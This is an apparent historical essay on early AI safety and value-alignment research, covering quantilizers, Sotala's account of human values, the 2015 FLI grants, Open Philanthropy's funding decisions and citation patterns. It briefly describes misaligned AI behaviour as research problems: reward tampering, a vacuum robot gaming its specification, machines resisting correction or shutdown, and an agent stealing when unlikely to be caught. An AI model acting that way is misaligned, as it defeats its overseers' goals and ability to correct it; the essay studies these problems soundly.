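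An agent of this kind will not gather information by any means that it expects to be very harmful. The Brown group gives the example of an agent that does not perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are unethical.

They also replied to Bostrom, who had argued in *Superintelligence* that a clever enough reinforcement learner would tamper with its own reward signal. They answered that this applies to an agent that tries to maximise the rewards it observes, but not to one that knows its reward function, because that agent judges its plans by the function and would gain nothing by tampering with the signal. They noted that Bostrom had suggested something similar. The reply is sound for agents of that kind, but it does not help with agents that must learn their goal from a signal, which they acknowledged was common in the field.

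Their list of open problems ends with the singularity. They thought most discussion of it was so abstract that ambiguous language could hide its assumptions. They wanted to restate the community's subject in terms of reinforcement learning, their own field, rather than dismiss it. They also admitted that exact solutions to large POMDPs are out of reach, so a practical agent would have to approximate.

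The closest thing to an exchange in the three volumes began in 2015, when Armstrong posed a problem. The Brown group proposed an answer in 2016, and the Tufts group criticised that proposal in 2017.

### Quantilizers

Taylor instead assumed that the agent's utility function would leave something out, and asked how to limit the damage. Her example was an agent that has to make money on the stock market but whose utility function does not penalize causing a crash.

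Her alternative to a maximiser, a "quantilizer", starts with a distribution γ over possible actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. It sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top 10%. MIRI described the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

The guarantee follows in two steps. Because the quantilizer squeezes all of its choices into a fraction *q* of the original distribution, it can make any given action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. So if *c*(*a*) is the hidden cost of action *a*, and is never negative, then

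expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under γ

Suppose a trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. One plan would make the most money but crash the market, costing everyone else a total of $1 million. The others do no harm, so the trader's expected cost to everyone else is $1,000. A maximiser would always pick the harmful plan, so its expected cost is $1 million. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so it has a 1% chance of causing the crash and an expected cost of $10,000, ten times the trader's. Using the quantilizer doesn't require anyone to know which plan is dangerous.

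Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with a guarantee of this kind, so a designer who wants more utility has to accept a weaker guarantee. A common objection to agents that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximiser to do their work. Quantilizing limits this risk if people hardly ever build one, because γ then gives that action a very low probability, which the quantilizer can raise by at most the same factor of 1/*q*.

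The method's safety depends on γ. If ordinary traders crash markets fairly often, a tenfold increase in the chance of a crash would be a disaster. Repeated decisions are also a problem. If a crash requires the same reckless trade on three consecutive days, a 0.1-quantilizer could make each trade ten times as likely and the crash 1,000 times as likely. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm.

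Another post from the same community, *When to Use Quantilization*, examines the assumption that hidden effects can be terrible but never wonderful. If the possible harm has a limit, the agent may as well maximise. If hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only copying γ exactly gives any guarantee. The post calls quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety and says the field had paid it too little attention. Language models have since made the idea easier to picture. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggests that a model trained only to predict human text could serve as γ.

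Riedl and Harrison's 2016 poster offered a possible source for such a distribution. Taylor needed a record of what people usually do, and their system collected stories about how people usually run an errand. They used typical behaviour as the goal, whereas she used it to limit the pursuit of some other goal. Although the two proposals reached the workshop separately, they would have fitted together quite well.

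### What a value learner should look for

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complained that people who wanted machines to learn human values had never defined what values were. Economists define a person's preferences by her choices and treat the mental processes behind them as a black box, which Sotala thought left out too much.

One of his examples is a test in which a small child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they understand that this will get them only two. A machine that inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude they prefer fewer treats. Brain researchers also distinguish wanting from liking, so a person can crave something without enjoying it.

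A machine also can't learn from a list of choices how to extend old values to new situations. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, that rule would have made every transcontinental flight a trespass. Congress and the Supreme Court limited the rule, presumably because landowners lost little by the change and travellers gained a great deal. A machine could not have worked this out without knowing why anyone had cared about owning the air.

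Sotala bases his own definition on value in the reinforcement-learning sense, which the letter-carrying robot learned to assign to the squares leading to the door. He suggests that the brain similarly groups situations that have led to reward into concepts, and attaches a positive or negative feeling to each concept. Human values, on this account, are concepts that carry such feelings, and people come to care about them for their own sake. The feelings spread much as the robot's values do. Someone who is afraid of snakes may start to refuse trips to the zoo, and later become anxious whenever somebody might invite him to one.

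A machine could therefore first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to predict how she would judge a new situation. To stop the machine from rewriting her brain to make her easier to please, Sotala would have it apply the same test to its own plans and rule out the rewriting if she would disapprove of it under her present values. He took part of this idea from Christiano.

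The evidence for Sotala's theory is suggestive at best. He draws on studies of how feelings predict people's choices, and on a DeepMind Atari-playing program that stored game positions of similar value close together, even when they looked different on screen. But he focuses on liking rather than wanting because of an intuition about which matters more. He also concedes that his theory is not specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher wishes.

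He admits this in a section he added after an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the paper had no evaluation. The reviewer's comment is a small example of what MIRI's authors could get more easily from an academic workshop than from LessWrong. Sotala cites psychologists, neuroscientists, Russell and a good deal of work from his own community, but none of the machine ethicists who had published alongside him in Austin. He also relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people mostly make up their moral reasons after reaching a judgement, which casts the same doubt on stated reasons as the experiment with the switched photographs.

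### From workshop to conference

In 2018 a full conference replaced the workshops. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, founded the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which first met in New Orleans on 2 and 3 February, alongside AAAI's main conference. The Partnership on AI, a body set up by large technology companies, sponsored a $1,000 best paper award, according to AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*.

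ACM SIGAI's announcement, *New Conference*, names three programme chairs: Francesca Rossi of IBM for AI, the economist Jason Furman for the workforce, and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price for philosophy. Rossi had spoken in Phoenix as a Future of Life grant recipient, and Price had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. So people with links to the existential-risk side helped run the conference, but their subject was now one of many. Three of the 12 topics in the call for papers, "value alignment", "human-level AI" and "controlling AI", were close to MIRI's interests. The others included fairness, law, jobs and AI for social good.

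Both sides continued to present papers there. The first conference included Carey's MIRI-funded criticism of the Berkeley framework and the Tufts group's comparison of norms with inverse reinforcement learning. In 2020 Riedl and Harrison's group presented its work on learning norms from *Goofus and Gallant*.

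## The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants and the other sources of money

The grant recipients who gave short talks in Phoenix in 2016 were funded by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity staffed almost entirely by volunteers. In 2015 FLI held the first grant competition intended to fund mainstream academic research on AI safety. The winners included Russell and several machine ethicists as well as MIRI and FHI, so the competition is the clearest case of the two communities receiving money from the same source. The groups at Georgia Tech and Tufts worked on value alignment in the same years with US military funding.

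### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI prepared for the grants by holding a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part, and Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's main donors, was the only funder. But the scientific committee came mostly from mainstream AI research and had no members from MIRI or FHI. It included Russell, Francesca Rossi, the three founders of DeepMind, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft.

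The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the programme, which had sessions on the economy, the law, and how and when people might build human-level AI. One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was on MIRI's subject. Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in it, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. FLI admitted no journalists and asked participants not to repeat one another's remarks without permission, so there is a record of who attended but very little of what they said to each other.

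Machine ethics had a small presence at the conference. Wendell Wallach and the philosopher James Moor attended. Wallach's biography in the conference booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), describes his book *Moral Machines* as a map of a field with several names, including "friendly AI". Yampolskiy and Fox, who thought machine ethics was the wrong approach altogether, would not have agreed that the two were one field. The booklet does not include Riedl, Scheutz or any of their co-authors.

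### The open letter and the research priorities

The conference produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". On 11 January, Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. The signatories included Russell and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. By the end of the year, the letter had more than 8,600 signatures.

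*AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). That version lists ten names, four of them professors and six of them people from Microsoft, DeepMind and the AI company Vicarious. The letter said, in mild terms, that AI had great potential and that people should research how to get the benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". A computer scientist could sign that without accepting any of Bostrom's argument, so the signatures are poor evidence that the signers framed the problem in the same way.

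A longer paper with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), is more informative. Its authors came from both academia and the AI safety community. Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at FHI, and Max Tegmark was FLI's president. They divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure that a system built to that specification does what people want. Security is about preventing tampering, and control is about what people can still do once a faulty system is running.

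Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. An engineer could prove that this robot meets its specification, but the specification is wrong because it should have required a clean floor. Nobody can verify a specification in the same way, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

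The second half of the paper applies the same four headings to machines that might one day surpass people in most mental tasks, and MIRI's topics fit neatly under them. Self-modifying AI comes under verification, value alignment under validity, corrigibility under control, and confining an AI under security, as protection against an attack from within. This made MIRI's problems look like harder versions of problems that engineers already had. Russell and his co-authors asked readers to accept only that there was a non-negligible chance of building such machines, and they pointed out that people insure their homes against fire for the same reason.

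The paper puts machine ethics mostly in its first half, among the short-term legal and ethical questions. Its example is a self-driving car that must weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost. For very capable machines, the paper describes it as doubtful that anyone could write down human preferences in this way, and suggests that the machine should learn them. The Tufts group later attacked this passage. Machine ethics and value alignment cover much the same subject, but the paper put them in different halves of the agenda that became the basis of FLI's competition.

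### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced on 15 January that he would give FLI $10 million for research. He said he agreed with the "leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He was already an adviser to CSER, which reported that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics (CSER, 2015).

About 300 applicants asked for a total of roughly $100 million. FLI invited the strongest quarter to send full proposals by 17 May (Future of Life Institute, 2015) and announced 37 winners on 1 July, about one in eight of the original applicants.

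FLI let universities take no more than 15% for overheads and told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, although 25 of the 37 awards were for at least that much. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) suggests that the pressure on budgets may have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw. GiveWell thought this might be one reason the winning projects included rather little on deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's most capable AI.

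The table lists some of the awards to university researchers, then all six awards to organisations in the rationalist safety community and effective altruism.

| Recipient | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---:|
| *University researchers* | | |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment and moral metareasoning | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi, Padua | Safety limits and ethical principles in group decisions | $275,000 |
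| Owain Evans, Oxford | Inferring human values | $227,212 |
| Vincent Conitzer, Duke | Building ethics into AI | $200,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | AI systems that explain themselves | $200,000 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on control and responsible innovation | $180,000 |
| *Rationalist safety community and effective altruism* | | |
| Nick Bostrom, FHI | A centre for research on AI strategy | $1,500,000 |
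| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism | Setting priorities in AI safety | $119,670 |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Rationality skills for AI researchers | $111,757 |
| Jacob Steinhardt, for CFAR's summer programme | Applied rationality and cognition | $88,050 |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | Forecasting the arrival and effects of AI | $49,310 |

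The Future of Life Institute's annual report puts the total for all 37 awards at $7.1 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million. The individual amounts add up to about $6.70 million. The six awards in the lower half of the table total $2.12 million, or 32% of that sum. Including the grants to Evans, Christiano and Sotala, who had ties to both sides, raises the share to 36%.

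Both percentages depend heavily on the grant to Bostrom's centre, which received 12 times as much as the median winner. Without that grant, the other five awards make up 12% of the remaining money. FHI was to run the centre with CSER. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI.

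At least 14 of the 37 winners had been in Puerto Rico, and they received a little over half of the money. This could mean that the conference gave them an advantage. It could equally mean that FLI had invited the people who were most likely to write good proposals on the subject, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations. Neither Riedl nor Scheutz led a winning project, and nor did Michael Littman of Brown. Rejected proposals are confidential, so it is unclear whether any of them applied. (Fuxin Li, also at Georgia Tech, won $121,642 for work on predicting when a neural network will make a mistake.)

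### One programme, several views of the problem

FLI's grant recipients held different views. MIRI referred to the "AI alignment problem" in its proposal and promised better toy models of corrigible agents, while Russell used "value alignment" in the title of his. Conitzer wanted to combine philosophy, psychology and computer science in a system that makes plausible moral judgements. He thought the system should consider rights, promises and intentions as well as consequences, which is close to what Arnold and colleagues asked for two years later.

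Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, won $196,650 with a proposal in which he criticized MIRI's work on machines that prove their successors trustworthy. He argued that such proofs run into paradoxes and need unrealistic assumptions about the world, "thus not proving much at all". He wanted to let a machine change itself in small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that experience supported. In the same round, Ramana Kumar of Cambridge won $36,750 to build toy agents that use the kind of proof Steunebrink criticized.

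Wallach, a machine ethicist, proposed three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, to introduce researchers working on safe and ethical machines to one another. These researchers were often unaware of efforts in neighbouring fields, so they missed gaps in their own work and repeated what others had already done. Donors worried about superintelligence paid for the project.

### Open Philanthropy's share

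Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder created by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 to Musk's donation. It had followed the competition from early on and decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

There was also a technical reason. FLI had set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for this round and had to spend $2 million a year for three years. It could spend the whole sum only if every project ran for three years. If it gave $100,000 of the first year's money to a one-year project, $100,000 would be left over in each of the next two years, and no three-year project could use it because the first year's money would already be spent. The new money removed the problem, and Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy also helped redesign about ten budgets to fit the rule.

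Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to fail in the first round. Ten advanced, and four eventually won grants. In its later review of the programme, Open Philanthropy attributed those four grants largely to his presence. It also estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off before it offered its money. After a year, six of those eight seemed to have gone fairly well.

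By the time of the review, the projects had been running for a year and a half. FLI reported that the 37 projects had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that the recipients had organised or attended 87 workshops. That is a respectable number of papers for such a short time, but the count does not show how many the researchers would have written without the grants.

Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that mentioned AI safety but in practice continued what the researchers were already doing. It named nobody, to avoid harming anyone's reputation. The project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* show how hard it can be to identify such proposals. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, for example, won $200,000 to extend KeYmaera, his program for proving that machines such as cars and aircraft are safe. He had already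 used it to analyse an aircraft collision-avoidance system. He said openly that he was building on existing work, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had called for more research of exactly this kind. An engineer may see the project as a needed extension of a working tool, but someone who thinks the danger lies in superintelligence may see it as old work with a new label.

The review also describes a possible effect on public funding. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over public funders than it had expected. If so, the $6.7 million in private grants may have helped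 direct a larger amount of public money, though Open Philanthropy was not sure that the competition, as opposed to the letter, had played any part.

### Money from the military

The groups at Georgia Tech and Tufts had military funding and did not depend on donors concerned with existential risk. The press release *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* lists DARPA and the Office of Naval Research as sponsors of Quixote. Arnold and colleagues thank the same naval office for a grant from its programme for multi-university teams. Neither document gives an amount.

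However, both give grant numbers, which normally include the year of the award. By that convention, the DARPA grant dates from 2011 and the two naval grants from 2014. All three therefore almost certainly began before the Puerto Rico conference, so the sponsors cannot have been responding to the open letter.

FLI, by contrast, worked with Russell and Toby Walsh in 2015 on a second open letter, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the end of the year. FLI also gave Heather Roff of the University of Denver $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of weapons should involve. The military-funded papers on value alignment did not concern weapons.

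A group's funding did not predict how it described the problem. Georgia Tech and Tufts both had military sponsors, but only Riedl and Harrison, at Georgia Tech, described it in terms of machines as intelligent as people. FLI funded Rossi and Conitzer, who worked on moral principles for ordinary machines. All of these researchers could have learned the phrase "value alignment" from reading Russell, regardless of who funded them.

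### Berkeley and MIRI in 2016

A year after the competition, Open Philanthropy made very different decisions about Russell's group and MIRI. In August 2016 it gave about $5.5 million over five years to help start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would draw more researchers into AI safety and help establish the subject as a normal part of AI research.

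Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and it explained at length why it decided against this. MIRI chose five of its best results from 2015 and 2016 for review by four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside academics. Dewey, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research would make AI safer.

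The reviewers were not impressed. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial, and thought the work was especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress.

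The one clear exception was a paper on machine-checked proofs by Fallenstein and Kumar, which a reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Both authors had won FLI grants that July, but they presented the paper in August, before most FLI projects had started, so their collaboration probably began before the funding.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for supporting MIRI despite these reservations. It was unsure of its own judgement because few people were qualified to assess the work, and because Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about it. It expected MIRI to have more trouble than other groups raising money from traditional sources. It also wanted to reward MIRI for having described the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention.

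One of Open Philanthropy's reservations was that it believed MIRI's way of presenting the problem had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of it. It also believed that some were reluctant to work on the risks for fear of being associated with MIRI. If this is right, MIRI, which did most to publicise the problem, also made it harder for university researchers to take it up, and a funder that wanted them to do so had good reason to fund Russell instead. But Open Philanthropy gave no examples, and its evidence presumably came from private conversations.

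### Building a field

Sociologists and other critics have since argued that philanthropy created the AI safety community as well as funding research. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make this case in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community". Its members hold it together through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

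Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They place rationalism and effective altruism in a family of ideologies that they trace to twentieth-century eugenics, and they argue that these ideologies drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence. The grant records cannot settle whether the ideologies descend from eugenics, but they are better evidence for the narrower claim that donors deliberately built a community.

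The funders largely agree with their critics on that point. Open Philanthropy described FLI's competition as a chance to take part in "early-stage field-building". It wanted academics who applied to feel that their time had been well spent, and it worried that rejected applicants might lose interest in AI safety. It saw itself as funding these wider effects on the field as well as the research.

Open Philanthropy's disclosures show how closely the funders and researchers were connected. Dewey had co-written the research priorities, then helped FLI run the competition based on them, and soon afterwards took charge of Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to fund FLI and led the investigation of MIRI. Muehlhauser had left MIRI for GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI, Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell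 analysts. Christiano and Steinhardt both won FLI grants and advised Open Philanthropy, which then asked them to review MIRI's papers.

To its credit, GiveWell published most of these connections itself in August 2015, and they were hard to avoid in such a small field. They still support Ahmed and colleagues' description, at least for the people who handed out the money. The description fits the recipients less well. About two-thirds of FLI's money went to researchers outside the community, and Open Philanthropy was satisfied that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor established safety researchers.

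### Whether the money changed the research

Some recipients had long been interested in the problem, and the grants made it easier for them to pursue it. Russell was writing about value alignment in November 2014, two months before Musk's gift. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington won $200,000 to develop planning programs that respect social norms. He and Oren Etzioni had warned in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe".

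Others said the money led to something new. Dietterich, who won $200,000, said his grant would "launch" work on how an AI can act cautiously when it encounters things its designers never anticipated. Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international funding. Both made these comments in FLI's announcement of their grants, so one would expect them to be positive.

Open Philanthropy's estimates are more useful, although it had little confidence in them and had not studied the projects in depth. It thought that eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism who would probably have done something similar anyway. It said much the same of at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy. It considered nine projects promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition, and another four seemed to it especially likely to help the field grow. On these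 estimates, the money made the least difference to the community that had warned about the problem, because its members were already working on it.

The size of the grants limited what they could do for anyone else. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy noted that this was less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. It could pay for part of a student's time or a few workshops, but it would not persuade a professor to redirect a laboratory. The grant to the Berkeley centre, which went to a professor who had already changed direction, came to about $1.1 million a year, some 18 times as much.

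## Who cited and worked with whom

Reference lists show what researchers had read, or at least thought they ought to mention, whereas grants show what donors thought of the work. Anyone can also recount the citations. The reference lists of five papers provide a small test of who cited whom. Three of the papers came from MIRI: its first research agenda (released in December 2014), Sotala's paper on human values, and its second agenda (announced on 27 July 2016). The other two are Berkeley's paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and the Tufts critique of learning values from behaviour.

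A cited work counts for a group if at least one of its authors belonged to that group. "Berkeley" means the four people who wrote the CIRL paper. The machine ethics column includes Riedl's, Scheutz's and Littman's groups, and the last column covers MIRI, FHI and close allies such as Yampolskiy. The research priorities paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark doesn't count for any group, because its authors came from both sides.

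| Paper | Entries | Berkeley | Machine ethics | MIRI, FHI and allies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI's first agenda, 2014 | 56 | 2 | 0 | own group |
| Sotala, 2016 | 51 | 2 | 0 | own group |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | 26 | own group | 0 | 1 |
| MIRI's second agenda, 2016 | 112 | 7 | 2 | own group |
| Arnold and colleagues, 2017 | 41 | 0 | own group | 7 |

MIRI and Berkeley cited each other a little. The Tufts group took 17% of its references from MIRI, FHI and their allies, but MIRI's papers cited almost no machine ethics. The two references counted as machine ethics in the second agenda are by members of Littman's group at Brown and are not about ethics. The first agenda does quote Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on safe agents, which might count under a broader rule. Berkeley cited no machine ethics. The Tufts group knew Russell's views from the joint research priorities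 and a magazine interview.

The widest gap in these lists is therefore between machine ethicists and everyone who wanted a machine to learn people's values as a reward or utility function, whether at MIRI or at Berkeley. Dates explain part of it, since the Tufts critique came out after MIRI's three papers. But the Andersons, and Wallach and Allen, had been publishing for years by then, and Muehlhauser and Helm had cited machine ethicists in 2012. The numbers are also small, with only one reference to MIRI or FHI in the CIRL paper.

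Four of the five papers cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and four cite Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Sotala leaves out Bostrom's book, although he was affiliated with MIRI. Arnold and colleagues leave out Ng and Russell, although they spend most of their paper on the faults of IRL. None of the five cites Shapiro and Shachter, who had used "value alignment" in a title in 2002.

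MIRI also cited itself less over time. At least 24 of the 56 references in the first agenda are by people at MIRI or FHI or their associates, compared with about one in five in the second. MIRI's reading had widened considerably in less than two years, but toward machine learning. It wanted the second agenda to highlight machine learning topics that looked tractable, and it explained how they fitted with "Concrete problems in AI safety", a research agenda led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain.

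### Mentions and arguments

Citation counts don't distinguish a courtesy mention from a source that a whole paper is about. Arnold and colleagues cite each of their seven rationalist sources exactly once, five of them in a single paragraph about the shift from machine ethics toward containment. All seven citations come before the group begins its own argument about intentions, reasons and norms.

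The Tufts researchers acknowledged MIRI, but they engaged more closely with the Brown group's paper on ethics as reinforcement learning. They mentioned it six times and disputed one of its claims, arguing that a system with norms written in logic can still learn by watching people. If contact is measured by whether a paper builds on or disputes the work it cites, their closest contact was with other academics.

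The Tufts group missed an academic paper that mattered more to their case. They had complained that an IRL agent cannot control which behaviour it sees. Researchers at Berkeley had made much the same complaint in June 2016 and proposed CIRL as the remedy. As Malik and colleagues later explained, ordinary IRL assumes a passive robot, whereas a robot in a CIRL game can act in response to the human before it knows what she wants. CIRL would not have answered the Tufts group's other objections, because a CIRL robot still does not explain its reasons and its reward function has the same trouble with norms that depend on the past. But the Tufts paper does not mention that the researchers it criticised had already moved on from the simplest version of the idea.

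MIRI's second agenda appeared the month after the CIRL paper and discusses it in a short passage on how to stop a machine from resisting correction. MIRI granted that uncertainty about its goal could make a machine careful around its operators. But it objected, much as it had in the corrigibility paper, that the incentives to resist them would return if the machine ever became confidently wrong. Carey and Yudkowsky later made longer versions of this objection. The CIRL paper is only one of the agenda's 112 references, but that citation reflects more of an exchange of ideas than the seven in the Tufts paper.

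A program that matched authors' names in the same agenda would find two links between MIRI and Brown's work on machine ethics, where there are none. The agenda cites David Abel for a paper on gradient boosting, a machine learning technique, and Michael Littman for one on learning algorithms that detect when they cannot make an accurate prediction. It does not cite the ethics paper that Abel and Littman wrote with MacGlashan, although they had presented it at the Phoenix workshop where Jessica Taylor, the agenda's lead author, presented her quantilizers. That paper also answered a problem posed by Armstrong, whose work the agenda cites repeatedly.

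Matching citations by author can also miss a link between fields. MIRI's second agenda cites three papers on human-robot interaction that the table leaves out because their authors belonged to none of its groups. Two, co-written by the roboticist Manuela Veloso, are about robots that show or narrate what they are doing. The third, by Thomaz and Breazeal, is about transparency in robots that learn from people. The Tufts researchers, who worked in a human-robot interaction laboratory, also wanted robots whose actions people could understand as they happened, but MIRI did not cite them.

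(Sotala's list has a smaller trap. It contains three entries by somebody called Russell, and one of those is the emotion psychologist James Russell.)

The CIRL paper's single rationalist citation also understates Berkeley's interest in rationalist work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took more from economics, citing three works on how employers set incentives, including "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". But later that year the same four people took up MIRI's shutdown problem in the Off-Switch Game. The link to MIRI would look much stronger if the table had used that paper to represent Berkeley. In the first sentence of a 2018 paper on faster algorithms, Malik and colleagues credited the value alignment problem to the CIRL paper and Bostrom's book.

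Reference lists can omit work that a community discussed. LessWrong readers discussed Riedl and Harrison's abstract in 2016, in the thread *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, but MIRI's second agenda does not mention the work.

### An ally on the wrong list

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) misdescribed some of the work it cited. It listed three groups of researchers as emphasising inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), including Arnold and colleagues, who had written that they "do not believe that IRL by itself can solve the problem" of training moral agents, and Riedl and Harrison, who had taken care to distinguish their story method from IRL.

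The mistake is stranger because Kim and colleagues sided with the Tufts group. They complained that researchers had worked on the "alignment" in value alignment and neglected the "value". They distinguished a mimetic approach from an anchored one. In the mimetic approach, a machine imitates what people do or say they prefer, so it would be as honest as the average person. In the anchored approach, the designer ties the machine's behaviour to a moral concept that is valuable in itself, such as honesty, so it would be honest regardless of how people behave.

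Kim and colleagues argue against pure imitation on the grounds that a description of what people do cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do. The fact that few people tell the truth, for example, does not make lying right. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would repair the inference. They reply that most people cheat a little, and that people don't want to have all the values they observe in one another, so they would hardly want machines to have them. They illustrate the danger with a robot wheelchair built by Johnson and Kuipers, which learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. (Kuipers had co-edited the 2016 workshop volume.) The wheelchair behaved well because the pedestrians did, but Kim and colleagues suggest that on a crowded New York street it would learn to jostle and become a "demon wheelchair".

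Their own proposal includes a test that a machine could apply without consulting anyone's moral intuitions. Suppose someone plans to steal a watch from a shop, and the reasons are

- *C*<sub>1</sub>: I want an item on display;
- *C*<sub>2</sub>: I can get away with taking it.

The plan passes the test only if the thief can rationally believe that *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and the theft could all still hold if everybody with the same two reasons also stole. They could not, because the shop would install security and *C*<sub>2</sub> would become false. The plan depends on other people not following it, so it fails the test.

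This is nearly the situation in ShopWorld, where the Tufts group's agent steals because it is unlikely to be caught. Under the rule proposed by Kim and colleagues, a low chance of being caught counts as one of the thief's reasons for stealing but does not justify the theft. The machine would still need facts, such as whether shops would add security, and Kim and colleagues would let it gather them by polling or observing people. They call this combination hybrid value alignment. Arnold and colleagues had also called their proposal a hybrid, and it too combined norms written in logic with learning from the world.

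A citation database would record the reference as a link between two papers on value alignment, which is accurate but of little use because it wouldn't reveal the error. One case can't establish how common such errors are, but it suggests that people working on the same problem, even those taking the same approach, were not reading one another closely in 2018.

Kim and colleagues also show that MIRI's ideas had spread. They cite MIRI's 2014 agenda first, and then the joint research priorities, when they report that some people consider value alignment a top priority in AI research. They trace the idea itself further back, to Alan Turing's remark that a machine must have contact with human beings so that it can adapt to their standards.

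### Co-authors and acknowledgements

Across the three workshops, nobody from MIRI or FHI wrote a paper with the groups at Georgia Tech, Tufts or Brown. The references in MIRI's second agenda include work that people in its circle did with other researchers. Owain Evans of Oxford worked with Andreas Stuhlmüller and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman on inferring the preferences of people who are ignorant or inconsistent. Armstrong wrote about safely interruptible agents with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. Christiano was a co-author of the "Concrete problems" agenda, along with Amodei and Olah.

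The rationalist AI safety community's partners were cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers, several of them in industry. This fits the shift in what MIRI cited. The community had little to do with machine ethicists, but its choice of partners suggests that it was not closed to outsiders in general.

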